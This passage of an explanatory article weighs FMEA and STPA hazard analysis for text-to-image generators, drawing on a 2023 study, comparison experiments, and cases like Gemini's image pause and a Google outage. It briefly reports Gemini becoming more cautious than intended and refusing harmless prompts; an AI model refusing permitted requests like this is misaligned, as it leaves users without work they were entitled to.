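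They also write that applying the methods at all three stages "created dialogue between siloed teams". No development team took part in the analyses, so this is a benefit they expect rather than one they observed.

### How new were the findings?

The easiest claim of novelty to check is about the language filter that drops new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The researchers first describe this as a failure that nobody had recognised, as far as they knew. Later they claim only that few people had discussed it for text-to-image models.

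Only the second claim holds up. In 2016 Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor found that software for identifying languages did worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets associated with white speakers. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist of offensive words used to filter C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups.

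Anyone who knew this earlier research could have predicted a similar failure in a filter for image captions. Rismani and colleagues applied the idea to image generators and added the concern about new words. Their finding is less original but more believable because others had already measured something close to it.

Later work on image data suggests that they also missed a way that filtering can fail. In 2024 Rachel Hong and colleagues studied a filter that keeps only images whose captions match them well. It excluded data about some groups, including LGBTQ+ people and older women, more often than data about others. This kind of filtering is the fifth of the six steps in the Parti data card, but the only failure of that step that the 2023 paper describes is letting badly matched pairs through, which is mainly a problem of image quality.

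Another of the paper's claims of novelty conflicts with its own citations. For the use stage, the researchers write that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed the failure to generate images of some cultural concepts. They call this a quality-of-service harm, meaning the product works worse for some groups. But for the product integration stage, they cite existing literature on quality-of-service harms from text-to-image models.

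At the same 2023 conference, Charlotte Bird, Eddie Ungless and Atoosa Kasirzadeh presented a typology of 22 types of risk from these models, ranging from data bias to malicious use, which they compiled from the literature without any hazard analysis. A team that wants a broad list of harms could get one faster by reading the typology than by doing a hazard analysis. But the typology does not show which of the team's own steps could cause those harms, and FMEA and STPA are more useful for that. The findings most likely to be new in the 2023 FMEA and STPA study are causes inside companies, such as late requirements, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

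### How do the methods compare elsewhere?

Evidence from other industries can partly make up for the missing control, though none of it concerns social harm.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven each applied the three methods to three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. For each method, a group had two hours of training, then two hours to list safety requirements for the system's software.

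| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of everything the groups reported, and they don't show how much each method missed. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. Each method's figures come from just three group reports, and the experimenters counted requirements without rating their importance.

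Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found less difference. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher found 22 hazards with STPA. Another, who had not seen those results, found 21 with FMEA. They matched 13 of the FMEA hazards to 11 of the STPA hazards, with two broad STPA hazards each covering two from the FMEA. Only the FMEA found the other eight on its list, including an attacker who poses as a measuring device, and only the STPA found the other 11 on its list.

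Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results overall, but that STPA identified causes in more detail, especially communication errors such as a delayed signal. This gives some support for using STPA to study communication between teams. But only one analyst used each method, so the difference could be due to the analysts rather than the methods. The two English hospital teams agreed with each other even less than the two analysts did, although both teams used FMEA. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error in the car system, possibly because it involves little human input, so we can learn little from the comparison about products that depend on several teams and an artist.

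The boldest claims for STPA come from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then revealed problems that had emerged in operation, which neither the participants nor the earlier teams had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants had used STPA to find real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

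Checking an analysis against problems that emerged later is a much better test than checking it against the literature. But most of the results are participants' survey answers, which don't measure how many of the hidden problems the participants found or missed, or how many false alarms they raised. One question asked whether STPA would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes, more reliably than current practice. Most participants thought so, but they already knew what had gone wrong. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

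### Would the analyses have anticipated real failures?

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after the chatbot produced historically inaccurate images, such as racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

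Both failures belong to the product integration stage. The analysts anticipated the second one well. Their published tables include a filter that rejects harmless prompts and limits on the model that stop users from creating the images they want. For the first, the tables list only the general hazard of an image that doesn't match the prompt. The analysts worried about too little diversity, but no published entry covers overcorrecting for it.

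STPA could have led Gemini's developers to the problem, because an instruction to vary the people in a picture is a control action, and it becomes unsafe when the prompt is about a particular historical group. But a tester without a special method could have found the problem by trying a few prompts about history. The Gemini case is therefore a good argument for testing the whole product, but a weaker one for hazard analysis. Raghavan didn't mention any misunderstanding between teams in his explanation.

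In January 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its Grok chatbot to create undressed images of real people. In their 2023 FMEA, Rismani and colleagues anticipated sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, but attributed them to sexual images left in the training data. Grok's users could upload a photograph of the victim. The product the researchers analysed accepts only text, so neither method led them to consider what someone might do with an uploaded photograph. They do advise teams to update both analyses when a system changes significantly, and adding photo editing is clearly such a change.

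The clearest example of a hazard that exists only between parts of a system comes from outside image generation. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google describe it in an article for USENIX, a computing association. In 2021, a Google program was automatically reducing the computing quotas of services that didn't use their full allowance. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low, and calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone, and the eventual reduction caused a significant outage.

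The program responded to the wrong figure as its designers intended, so testing its algorithm would not have revealed the problem. The program had received wrong feedback and the engineers had received none, much like the product team in the 2023 study, which received no feedback from the image filters. The outage is good evidence that such gaps can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that STPA finds them in time. It is unclear from the article whether anyone had analysed the program before the outage, and a missing notification is much easier to spot afterwards.

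### What happens when companies try the methods?

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Only two were engineers, and most of the others were researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer used a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. Introducing each method took about five minutes and discussing it took about ten, so the answers are first impressions.

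Participants liked the structure that both methods would bring to work that was often improvised. Some valued STPA because it also covers the other systems and people that a model affects. But at least some companies were already looking beyond the model, if less systematically. Participants usually began an assessment by mapping possible harms to people, and some managers examined how product teams worked. A fair test of FMEA or STPA would therefore compare it with this existing practice as well as with a fairness metric.

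The main obstacles participants named were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. The people who assess a product may also have no power to change it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". STPA seemed to need more preparation than FMEA, because it requires more coordination between teams and participants were less familiar with its way of thinking. They wanted concrete evidence that it worked before exploring it further.

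They also wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model, such as an image generator, that has no single defined use. The 2023 study avoided this difficulty by using a hypothetical case of one filmmaker with one client. That made the analysis manageable, but a company would have to repeat at least part of it for other important uses, such as advertising or schoolwork.

Even a thorough analysis leaves some questions open. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make the software slightly safer, but neither would settle whether anyone should automate that judgement.

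Google's reliability engineers have much more experience with STPA. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers could address before they caused an outage. The paper doesn't estimate how many of these scenarios would have happened. It counts privacy breaches among the losses Google must prevent, but its results are about reliability. Engineers can agree more easily that an outage is a loss than on whether a picture is demeaning, so STPA may not work as well for social harms.

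Getting other engineers to use STPA has been difficult. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Software engineers had found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but irrelevant to their work, so the trainers added examples from Google. In aviation, Thomas and Van Houdt recommend including an expert facilitator, a role that typically requires years of experience on large projects.

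But a team may benefit from doing only part of the analysis. Holthaus reports that Google's teams often find missing or inadequate feedback when they draw the control structure. In one case, a four-box diagram was enough to show that a controller lacked information it needed. A team working on an image generator could draw the control structure first and then decide whether a full STPA is worth the effort.

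Language models might also reduce the work for human experts. The 2025 paper on STPA for frontier AI suggests that they could do more of the analysis because STPA's steps are systematic. This is plausible for the repetitive work of listing unsafe control actions. Finding out who really tells whom what is harder, and a model with only public documents would have the same trouble as the 2023 researchers. It would need access to the company's schedules and internal messages to discover, for example, that the filtering requirements usually arrive late.
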